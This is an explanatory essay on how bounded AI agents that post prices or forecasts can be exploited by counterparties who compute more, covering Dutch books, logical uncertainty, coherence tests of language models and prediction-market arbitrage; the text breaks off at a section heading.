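# Exploitability of bounded AI agents by computationally stronger counterparties

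## What it means to be out-computed

An agent is exploitable if another party can gain at its expense because of the way it computes. The idea has roots in two older fields. In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti asked what conditions a person's betting odds must meet so that no bookmaker can make a sure profit from them. Game theorists asked what a player can secure against an opponent with other interests. Both mostly assumed people who could work out everything that follows from what they know. Real agents, including AI agents that trade, forecast or bargain, are bounded, meaning they don't have enough time and memory to do this. The open question is what a bounded agent can still secure when its counterparty (whoever trades, bets, plays or bargains with it) can compute more.

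### A bet on a hard bit

Suppose in each round somebody multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. A share pays 1 if the middle binary digit of the smaller prime is 1, and 0 otherwise. An AI agent has to post a price and trade one share at that price with a counterparty, who chooses whether to buy or sell. The agent cannot factor the product in the time it has. The digit is 1 in about half of the rounds, and the agent has no better way to predict it, so it posts 0.5 every time.

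The counterparty can factor the number. When the digit is 1, it buys for 0.5 and collects 1. When the digit is 0, it sells for 0.5 and pays nothing out. It wins 0.5 every round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Someone who picked sides by tossing a coin would expect to break even over the same number of rounds, and would usually finish within about 100 of zero.

The agent's prices are hard to fault. They are coherent, at least on a natural reading, because 0.5 for a 1 and 0.5 for a 0 match the probabilities of a fair coin. Nobody who shares the agent's ignorance can therefore construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens. The prices are also calibrated, because the event happens about half the time when the agent says 0.5. No other fixed price would have done better in hindsight. A price of 0.7, for example, loses 0.3 when the digit is a 1 and 0.7 when it is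 a 0, for an average loss of 0.5, the same as at a price of 0.5.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) discusses a close relative of this bet. An agent chooses between an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π and an option that pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, recommends computing the digit before choosing, but the agent cannot compute it. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, since a digit that the agent cannot predict better than a coin toss is worth 0.5 to it. Nobody picks the agent's side of the bet in this version, so 0.5 is an excellent estimate to choose by. If someone who can compute the digit decided which side the agent gets, the agent would lose money by relying on the same estimate.

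### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

The agent in the hard-bit bet has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a known computation will output. It isn't missing any fact about the outside world, because the published number determines both primes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with empirical uncertainty. One has to look at a coin that landed out of sight to learn which side is up, but one can work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even just by thinking, and looking around won't help.

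Probability theory does not allow the second case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so A logically implies B. An agent that is certain of A must then be certain of B, even if it has never computed a digit of π. By the same reasoning, the price of the hard bit must be 0 or 1, not 0.5. *Logical Induction* traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

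One possible fix is to enforce the rule only after someone has proved the implication. That permits a price of 0.5, but it also permits 0.9 and 0.01, and gives no reason to prefer any of them. A bigger computer would let an agent work out more consequences, but never all of them. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes a coherent distribution over mathematical claims as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach if it could think forever. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation, so estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to obey them. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory.

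The agent's prices are therefore coherent only over the outcomes it cannot rule out. They are incoherent on de Finetti's formulation, because only one value of the digit was ever logically possible, and at a price of 0.5 the counterparty can always leave the agent betting on the other value. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, observe that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't can run a Dutch book of this sort. An agent would have to be logically omniscient to avoid every such book.

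### Polynomial time and circuit size

An agent "cannot compute" something when the number of steps required grows too fast with the size of the input. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of multiplying two n-digit primes, which takes about n² steps by the school method. The number of steps in the fastest known method for recovering the primes from their product grows roughly like 2 to the power n^(1/3). Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of size 1,000, n² is a million, while 2^n has 302 digits.

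Aaronson himself states the obvious objection to the definition, which is that an algorithm that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps does not, although the second is far faster in practice. He defends the definition because it has matched practical experience remarkably often. It is also convenient, because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. The objection still partly applies to an agent in a market, because a trader who needs a minute to work out a price can lose steadily to one who needs a second, even though the theory classes both as efficient.

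Circuit size is another way to measure computation. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations (and, or, not) that takes inputs of one length, and its size is the number of operations in it. While a single program must handle inputs of every length, a circuit designer can make a new circuit for each length and build in facts that took years to discover. Limits on circuit size therefore cover a counterparty who prepared extensively before the first round, as long as the results fit in the circuit.

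Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The belief that it is hard depends on the belief that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking a proposed factorization is easy, so if the two classes were equal, factoring would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though it might still be too slow to use. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that if P equaled NP, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

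Particular problems can also turn out to be easier than expected, even if P ≠ NP. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and RSA, a common encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring, was unaffected. Still, an agent that assigns a bit a probability of 0.5 because nobody can compute it is guessing about what its counterparties can do, and that guess can become outdated.

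### Computation, information and knowledge of the agent's program

Three advantages could earn a counterparty its 0.5 per share. It may compute more than the agent, like the one that factors the number, have more information, like someone who saw the coin land, or know the agent's program. People often confuse these advantages, partly because the agent's losses look the same in each case.

Computation and information are easy to confuse because one can substitute for the other. The person who chose the two primes can win the hard-bit bet with a pocket calculator. Pseudorandom generators make this trade-off explicit. A generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. By definition, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the long string from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note an equivalent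 condition, due to Andrew Yao, that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A counterparty who holds a 128-bit seed can reproduce the string at once, while one without it could try all 2^128 seeds, about 3 × 10^38. Nobody has proved that such generators exist either, although there are many plausible candidates and modern cryptography depends on them.

Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, measures uncertainty for an observer with unlimited computing power, so by this measure a deterministic calculation never adds information. Once the product of the primes is public, the hard bit contains no further information for anyone, even though knowing it is worth 0.5 a round. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a useful measure has to depend on the observer, since the same data can look random to one observer and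 structured to another.

A counterparty that knows the agent's program has a separate advantage, which giving the agent more computing power does not remove. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. One pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the certain 1/2, and pays 0 otherwise. A counterparty needs only a copy of the program and enough computing power to run it to set the payoffs in advance. If the agent had unlimited computing power and chose deterministically, it would know both payoffs and therefore its own choice. It would then prefer the option it had not chosen, which is a contradiction.

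*Logical Induction* describes a similar share, which pays 1 if its own price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent from the hard-bit bet has to price it. If the agent posts less than 0.5, the counterparty buys a share worth 1. If it posts 0.5 or more, the counterparty sells it a worthless one. Either way the agent loses at least 0.5, as much as on the hard bit, but here a faster computer would not reduce the loss.

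Real bets can mix these advantages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, relays Patrick McKenzie's report that a prediction market on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The market concerns only when the answer arrives, so its price reflects guesses about research groups as well as about mathematics. Some traders may be much better informed than others. Basu and Sabin report that Scott Aaronson, the author of the 2011 essay, was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results. McKenzie had stayed out of the market partly because he did not think his sources were better than the marginal buyer's.

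Mowshowitz also describes a forecast in which Anthropic's model Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within a 40-day window. By Claude's own later account, its largest mistake was ignoring the question's hint that a proof might already exist. An agent that posts prices can make the same mistake by treating a stranger's eagerness to trade as uninformative.

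### Three measures of exploitation

How badly the hard-bit bet reflects on the agent depends on what counts as exploitation. The oldest standard is the Dutch book, in which the counterparty is sure to profit. The counterparty makes a sure profit of 0.5 every round if only logically possible cases count, but it has no sure profit if every case the agent cannot rule out counts, because as far as the agent can tell, each bet might have gone the other way.

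*Logical Induction* uses a different standard, unlimited profit at limited risk. Its traders are algorithms that buy and sell at prices set by the agent's beliefs. Each day, a trader has a possible net worth for every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs published so far. The trader exploits the agent if these possible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 0.5 a day until the proof appears, and then gains 0.5 a day without risk.

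The counterparty in the hard-bit bet also exploits the agent in this sense, if the betting never ends and each digit becomes public at the end of its round. It never risks more than 0.5, and its winnings grow without limit. If the betting stops after 10,000 rounds, the agent still loses 5,000, but this definition doesn't count that as exploitation because the counterparty's winnings are bounded.

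In repeated games, the usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by committing to a strategy to which the other player best responds. A seller who can credibly refuse to go below 9 will get about 9 from a buyer who values the goods at 10, however clever the buyer is. Gains up to the Stackelberg value come from the power to commit, so only earnings above it count as exploiting the way the other side computes.

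For the hard bit, the answer under this standard depends on whether the agent may decline to trade. If the agent must post a price and cannot factor, it loses 0.5 on average at any price, so the Stackelberg value is 0.5 and the counterparty earns no more than that. If the agent may decline, declining is its best response and the Stackelberg value is zero, so the counterparty's entire 0.5 gain is excess if the agent trades anyway.

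### What to ask of a guarantee

In the hard-bit bet, the agent stays calibrated against any counterparty but still loses, because calibration bounds only the gap between stated and observed frequencies. A guarantee can therefore be assessed by which counterparties it covers, what quantity it bounds and what the agent gives up for it. Refusing every bet protects the agent against all counterparties and bounds the right quantity, its losses, at zero. But the agent gives up every gain it could have made, including gains from counterparties who know less than it does.

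The guarantee in *Logical Induction* covers only traders that run in polynomial time, which leaves out a counterparty that factors large numbers by brute force. It rules out unlimited profit at limited risk, but does not bound the loss in advance. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. Its good properties hold only in the long run.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent in practice what odds to bet at on a single open conjecture, or how best to use ten hours on a given computer for an arbitrary problem. They instead require an agent to learn over a long run of decisions. If the remote binary digits of π are unpredictable for an agent with its resources, it must converge to betting 50-50 on them, but it need not start there. An agent that starts at a probability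 of 0.9 and takes 10,000 rounds to reach 0.5 meets the requirement, however much it loses in those rounds.

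## Coherence and guaranteed losses

The oldest guarantee for an agent that posts coherent prices is that nobody can build a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The guarantee holds however much the counterparty can compute, provided the two sides agree on which outcomes are possible. It rules out only sure losses, so a coherent price of 0.5 did not protect the agent in the hard-bit bet.

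De Finetti's theorem, from 1937, identifies the price lists that carry this guarantee. The agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for each event in a finite list. At that price, it will buy or sell shares that pay 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem states that no Dutch book exists if and only if the prices agree with at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. If the prices come from a distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero under it, so no combination of bets can lose money in every outcome. The converse, that incoherent prices always admit a Dutch book, is a little harder to prove.

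*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why the "if and only if" is useful for testing AI systems. A tester needs only the system's answers and the logical relations between the questions, so the test can run before anyone knows the outcomes. If the answers pass, no other test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

### The largest sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. They divide the possibilities into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events jointly distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if atom j belongs to event i and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the agent's price for event i. A counterparty that buys b_i shares of event i gains b_i(M_ij − p_i) in atom j, and a negative b_i means that it sells. It looks for the stakes that make its worst atom as good as possible:

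ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The constraint caps the total number of shares, since repeating the trades could otherwise increase any sure profit without limit. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the number of atoms and events.

In one of their examples, a language model forecast a stock's return the next day, z, in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The last range is the union of the other two, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. At the model's probabilities, a counterparty can buy a contract on each narrow range that pays 1/3 if the return lands there, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a contract on the wide range with the same payout for 0.2722.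 If the return lands in either narrow range, the 1/3 that the counterparty collects covers the 1/3 that it owes. If the return lands elsewhere, nobody owes anything. The counterparty keeps about 0.011 in every case.

### Sure profit as a distance

The counterparty's profit of 0.011 is also the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single price. The prices of the two narrow ranges add up to 0.0334 less than the price of the wide one. Raising each narrow range's price by 0.0111 and lowering the wide range's price by 0.0111 makes them coherent, at about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. Any other correction has to move at least one price further.

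A duality argument shows that the two numbers always match. Fix the counterparty's stakes. Its profit in the worst atom equals its expected profit under the worst probability distribution π over atoms, because an average can't be lower than its lowest term. So ℓ(p) is the best the counterparty can do if it picks stakes first and an opponent then picks π. For fixed π the expected profit is linear in the stakes, and for fixed stakes it is linear in π. Both choices come from closed, bounded, convex sets, so the minimax theorem allows the two sides to swap turns without changing the value. Now π comes first. The counterparty's best reply is to put its whole stake on the event whose price differs most from the probability that π gives it, and it earns exactly that difference. Hence

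ℓ(p) = min over π of max over i of |π(E_i) − p_i|

This is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. It is zero only if some probability distribution matches every price, which gives de Finetti's theorem, including the half missing above.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives the same proof and traces the history. In 2002, Schervish and colleagues proposed grading incoherence by the normalized guaranteed loss, and in 2015 De Bona and Finger showed that measures of this kind coincide with measures based on distance. Grading matters because practically everyone would fail a yes-or-no test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' conditional probabilities satisfied four inequalities to within one part in 100 million. No combination of model and subject area passed on more than 0.206% of the pairs of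 statements. At that tolerance, models with trivial errors fail along with models that contradict themselves badly.

Moving to coherent prices also improves accuracy, in a limited sense. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is written as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result of Predd and colleagues to show that replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. In the stock example, the repaired prices above cut the sum of the three squared errors by about 0.0004 whatever the return is, a small gain because the original prices were only slightly incoherent.

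Coherence implies almost nothing about accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, yet whose prices are perfectly coherent. Their measure depends on which events the tester asks about, and adding questions can raise the sure profit but never lower it.

### The cost of checking coherence

The linear program is fast only if there are few atoms. In the stock example, four ranges of return give four atoms. Fifty unrelated yes-or-no claims give 2^50 atoms, about a quadrillion, which makes a program that lists them all impractical.

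An agent with polynomial time probably can't reliably tell whether its own prices are coherent, however clever its method. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed in 1988 that checking the coherence of a list of probabilities for logically linked claims is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. Suppose, for example, that every claim on the list has a price of 1. Those prices are coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

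A bounded agent can still be coherent. It can imagine one complete scenario and price every claim at 1 if it holds there and 0 if it doesn't. It could also draw 100 scenarios and price every claim at the fraction of those same 100 in which it holds. Both methods take little computation if finding a possible scenario is easy, but the prices are crude. The first makes the agent far too confident, and the second can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero. A bounded agent generally cannot estimate each claim's probability from the relevant evidence and also ensure that thousands of such estimates are consistent with each other.

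The difficulty also limits the counterparty, which has to find the inconsistency and confirm that its bets win in every atom. The agent loses nothing from a flaw in its prices that nobody can find. Its exposure therefore depends on how many linked claims its counterparties can examine at once.

Dragonevskiy uses this fact to define a series of weaker standards, which limit the counterparty to books that involve at most k claims. At k = 2, the counterparty can catch an agent whose prices for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, or who quotes different prices for two wordings of one claim. At k = 3, it can also catch errors about conjunctions and simple inferences. For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time. A thousand claims contain about 166 million triples, each with at most eight combinations of true and false, so checking them all is laborious but feasible, whereas the full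 set could have 2^1000 combinations. The sure profit never falls as k rises, and reaches the full ℓ(p) when k equals the number of claims.

An agent whose prices are coherent at one level can still be incoherent at the next. Suppose an agent prices a win by each of three horses in a race at 0.5. Any two of these prices are coherent together, since the third horse might have no chance. But a counterparty that can combine all three can sell the agent a bet on each horse that pays 1/3 if that horse wins. The counterparty collects 0.5 in total and pays out at most 1/3, for a sure profit of at least 1/6.

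### Dutch books against language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested models at the lower levels of such a ladder. They generated groups of linked questions about real events and applied ten consistency rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. For each group they computed the profit a counterparty could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose prices move as others trade with it. This measure penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Prices of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation score 0.010, while prices of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, and the linear program gives 0.05 for each pair. The heavier penalty seems right for a forecaster of rare events, since 0.01 may be a tenth of the correct price.

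With the 0.5 and 0.6 pair as the threshold for failure, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the questions that Paleka and colleagues took from forecasting platforms. It failed on 27% of the pairs in which one event implied another.

Andrews and Sarkar instead compute the best book over an entire set of events. They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The full study covered 15 models, 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) and 365,100 answers. The mean sure profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. By the duality result, even the closest coherent forecast differed from at least one of the Mistral model's prices by about 20 percentage points on average. The sure profit against GPT-OSS-120B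 was still at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005.

Asking linked questions increased guaranteed losses. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and added 16 questions about their joint behavior, mean sure profit more than doubled, rising by 0.0024. Some of that rise came from having more questions to bet on, so they also compared sets of equal size, only one of which had joint questions that added up to a question already in the set. Sure profit was still higher with the linked questions, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

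Irrelevant remarks also affected the sure profit, in some cases raising it tenfold. The largest increases came when the requester mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, or expressed optimism about the stock. A remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70% also had a measurable effect. Even if an optimistic requester knew something about the stock, that would justify different prices, not prices that contradict each other. These experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, and only stock returns, so the size of the effects for other models and quantities is uncertain.

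#### One conversation or many

Much of the incoherence disappears when a model has its other answers in context. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical each time. The model mostly repeated the same errors when it answered each question in isolation.

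Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested three models for three kinds of Dutch book, with ten scenarios for each kind. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and kind. When they were asked within one conversation, the overall rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% (one scenario in 30) for Gemma 4. The test was small, with 30 scenarios per model, but its results agree with those of the larger one.

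A deployed agent often answers in separate sessions, so the worse figure applies when a counterparty can open several. The counterparty can ask for the price of an event in one session and of its complement in another, then trade on any inconsistency between the two prices. An agent that kept a shared record of its quoted prices would be harder to exploit this way, but checking each new price against a long record is again the NP-complete problem.

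Dragonevskiy suggests that ordinary training produces part of this incoherence. Suppose a training corpus has two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes 60% of the formal text, and the second writes 60% of the casual text. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in formal contexts and 0.4 in casual ones. If the model trades at these probabilities, a counterparty can use casual language to buy, for 0.4, a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, then use formal language to sell it back for 0.6. The counterparty keeps 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the corpus perfectly. The model is right to treat style as evidence about the author when it predicts text, but when it posts prices, the counterparty chooses the style, and that choice is not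 evidence about the claim.

Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and found that their prices were close to coherent within a single question format. Sets of bets that combined formats, or a claim with its negation, earned up to 0.15 per unit staked.

#### Confidence and calibration

Calibration does not imply coherence. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even if some of the questions contain easier ones as parts. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions that need two steps of reasoning. Supplying the answer to the first step can only make a question easier, so confidence should not fall. A Qwen reasoning model's confidence fell on 31% of the questions.

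They measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Chance can affect this measure, which also assumes that the spread of a model's answers reflects its beliefs. When the model stated its confidence directly, the violation rate was only 4.9%. Matta and colleagues attribute this to the model reporting near-certainty about almost everything, which can make a model look coherent, as with the forecaster sure of a 150% rise.

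#### Incoherence over time

A counterparty can also exploit how an agent updates its beliefs. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, compare a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions it expects to make after new data. Exact Bayesian updating makes these equal. Suppose an agent prices an event at 0.6 today but, by its own probabilities for tomorrow's news, will price it at 0.5 on average. A counterparty sells the agent a share in the event for 0.6. It also buys a contract from the agent for 0.5, which the agent considers fair, that pays the agent's price for the share tomorrow. The counterparty then uses that payment to buy the share back, keeping 0.1 whatever the news. To plan this, the counterparty has to know the agent's updating rule.

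Reason and colleagues show that when liability is bounded, the largest sure loss such a scheme can cause is a fraction D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the two predictions. For a single yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities. Here D is 0.1, so the fraction is about 9%.

Filbry and colleagues found that language models without a reasoning mode drifted far from Bayes' rule as evidence accumulated. By the end of two guessing games, the probability these models gave the right answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player's. Reasoning closed most of the gap, and access to a programming environment let Gemini 2.5 Pro match the ideal player even where the exact calculation had no closed form. Extra computation therefore makes models much more coherent, at least when they update within one conversation.

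#### Coherence and accuracy

More coherent models also tend to forecast better. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between sure profit and Brier score was 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy, with sure profit varying by a factor of about 100 while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort the accuracy figures but not the measure of coherence.

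Paleka and colleagues also found a positive relation, though its strength depended heavily on the check. Consistency of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The figures for negation were 0.60 and −0.36. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, not much higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The relation may therefore arise because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

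Making a forecaster more coherent did not reliably make it more accurate in experiments by Paleka and colleagues. Their system asked a model several linked questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. This made it more consistent on the rules it enforced, but not reliably on others. The result does not contradict the theorem that coherent repair always lowers the total squared error, because the theorem concerns the total over the linked questions, while the system reported only its answer to the original one. The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the inconsistency is small.

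Training on accuracy may be the better way to improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its consistency violations on the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target them. Dragonevskiy trained models directly against a betting adversary, which cut exploitability on negation by a factor of about 100, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative prices until the training objective also included calibration. Even then, some of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence came from near-maximal confidence on most questions.

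### Sure profits in prediction markets

The models in these tests lost no money because nobody could trade at their prices. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, people trade at each other's prices, so incoherent prices can lose them money. A share pays $1 if an event happens, so anyone who can buy one share in every candidate in an election for less than $1 in total has a sure profit. The prices come from many people's orders, so they can be incoherent even if no single trader's beliefs are. The loss falls on whoever left a badly priced order open.

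Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders extracted $39.6 million this way between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from mismatches between the "yes" and "no" shares of a single question, and about $29 million from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. The most profitable account made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions.

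Inconsistencies between separate markets yielded only about $95,000, perhaps partly because they are hard to find. To look for them among markets on the 2024 US election, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model examine 46,360 pairs. It marked 1,576 as logically dependent, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual review left 13. Traders in 2024 faced the same search and could lose money if they misread a rule.

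#### How much was executable

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted a profit only if they could trace in the record how a trader had locked it in. For the period Saguillo and colleagues studied, these profits came to $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier figure. The total for all periods in the paper was $1.12 million.

The gap comes mostly from what each study counted. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made within about an hour and allowed the trader to leave out unlikely outcomes. A trader who buys "yes" and waits 40 minutes to buy "no" risks a price change, and one who leaves out an unlikely outcome can lose if it occurs, so some of the $39.6 million was a reward for risk. Gebele and colleagues required either a complete set within ten minutes or a conversion through Polymarket's own software within about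 ten seconds of the purchases. They also left out mismatches between "yes" and "no" on a single question, because Polymarket keeps one order book for both sides. Their criteria probably miss some real Dutch books, but their smaller figure is closer to what this section means by a sure profit.

Gebele and colleagues also show that traders can't always take a sure profit before settlement. In a race between A, B and C, a "no" share on A plus a "no" share on B pays the same as $1 plus a "yes" share on C, whoever wins. Polymarket lets traders convert the two "no" shares into the cash and the "yes" share immediately, but not the reverse. In order books from April and May 2026, they found 36 episodes of mispricing in the convertible direction and 2,098 in the other, where traders had to hold a full set until the result. Being able to take the profit immediately seems to keep prices consistent.

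Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 75 million order book snapshots from 173 basketball games. They found only seven usable price mismatches within single markets, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Gebele and colleagues suspect that mismatches of this kind come from faults in the data feed. Cheng, Yang and Zou also found 290 mismatches between markets. A share in a team winning by more than a certain margin should never cost more than a share in that team simply winning, but it can, because the two shares trade on separate order books.

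These 290 episodes had a median duration of 16 seconds and a median return of about 1%. In 77% of them, the orders available averaged under 15 shares, enough for a profit of around 15 cents. Here, the small size of the agent's offers limits how much it can lose to a fast counterparty.

### Why nobody prices everything together

An obvious remedy is to have one market maker price all the linked claims from a single probability distribution. The logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, does this. If traders hold q_ω shares of outcome ω, its price is

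e^(q_ω/b) / Σ_τ e^(q_τ/b)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and b sets how quickly prices respond to trades. The price of a broader claim is the sum of the prices of the outcomes in which it is true. These prices are coherent by construction, but a race between 20 horses has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible finishing orders, so the sums are enormous.

Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing the exact price is #P-hard, even if traders may only bet that a certain horse finishes in a certain position. A shortcut is therefore unlikely. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, which is generally thought to be much harder than finding one solution.

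Their proof uses market prices to solve a hard counting problem. A table of zeros and ones records which horses may finish in which positions. Its permanent is the number of finishing orders that use only allowed positions, and computing it is #P-hard. Let N be n! + 1, one more than the number of possible orders of n horses. Chen and colleagues choose the number of shares sold so that e^(q/b) equals N + 1 for each allowed combination of horse and position and N for each forbidden one. The sum in the denominator of the pricing formula is then the permanent of a table whose entries are N + 1 and N. Dividing these entries by N leaves remainders of 1 and 0, so dividing the whole sum by N leaves the count for the original table as the remainder. The sum can be calculated from prices in this market and a series of smaller ones, each with one horse and one position fewer than the last. A market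 maker that could compute exact prices quickly could therefore also solve the #P-hard counting problem quickly.

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result beyond Hanson's formula to a class of market makers with other pricing rules. Matching traders' bets of this simple type directly with each other, without a market maker, takes polynomial time, but many bets may then go unmatched.

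A problem that is hard in the worst case may still have good approximations. In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) replayed about 88,000 trades on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have 2^63 possible sets of results. Their market maker lets related prices become inconsistent as people trade, then periodically moves them to the nearest coherent prices using integer programming, a type of optimization over whole numbers. The profit a trader can guarantee again equals a distance to the coherent prices, here measured to fit the market maker's pricing rule. The full correction was sometimes too slow, especially with many games still to play. A faster method enforces only a chosen list of constraints, much like a low level of Dragonevskiy's ladder, and leaves the remaining inconsistencies for traders to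 find.

Kroer and colleagues want to remove these inconsistencies partly so that their market maker pays traders for information rather than computation. Whoever computes fastest profits from each inconsistency that remains. But the market maker's worst-case loss has a fixed limit even when the correction is incomplete, so an agent can bound its losses without first making its prices coherent.

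## Regret and bounded loss against any counterparty

An agent can limit its losses to a counterparty with unlimited computing power by learning from its own results or by adjusting its prices as others trade. Learning from results limits the agent's regret, which is the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the payoff the agent received.

Suppose an agent chooses one of k actions in each of n rounds. Every payoff lies between 0 and h, and after each round the agent sees what every action would have paid. If action a pays u_i(a) in round i, and the agent chose a_i, its regret per round is

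(1/n) [max over a of Σ_i u_i(a) − Σ_i u_i(a_i)]

Low regret guarantees low losses only if one of the available actions is safe. The agent that had to trade in every round of the hard-bit bet lost 5,000 with no regret, since no fixed price would have done better. If the agent may decline to trade, declining pays 0 in every round, so its total loss cannot exceed its total regret.

### Why a predictable agent fails

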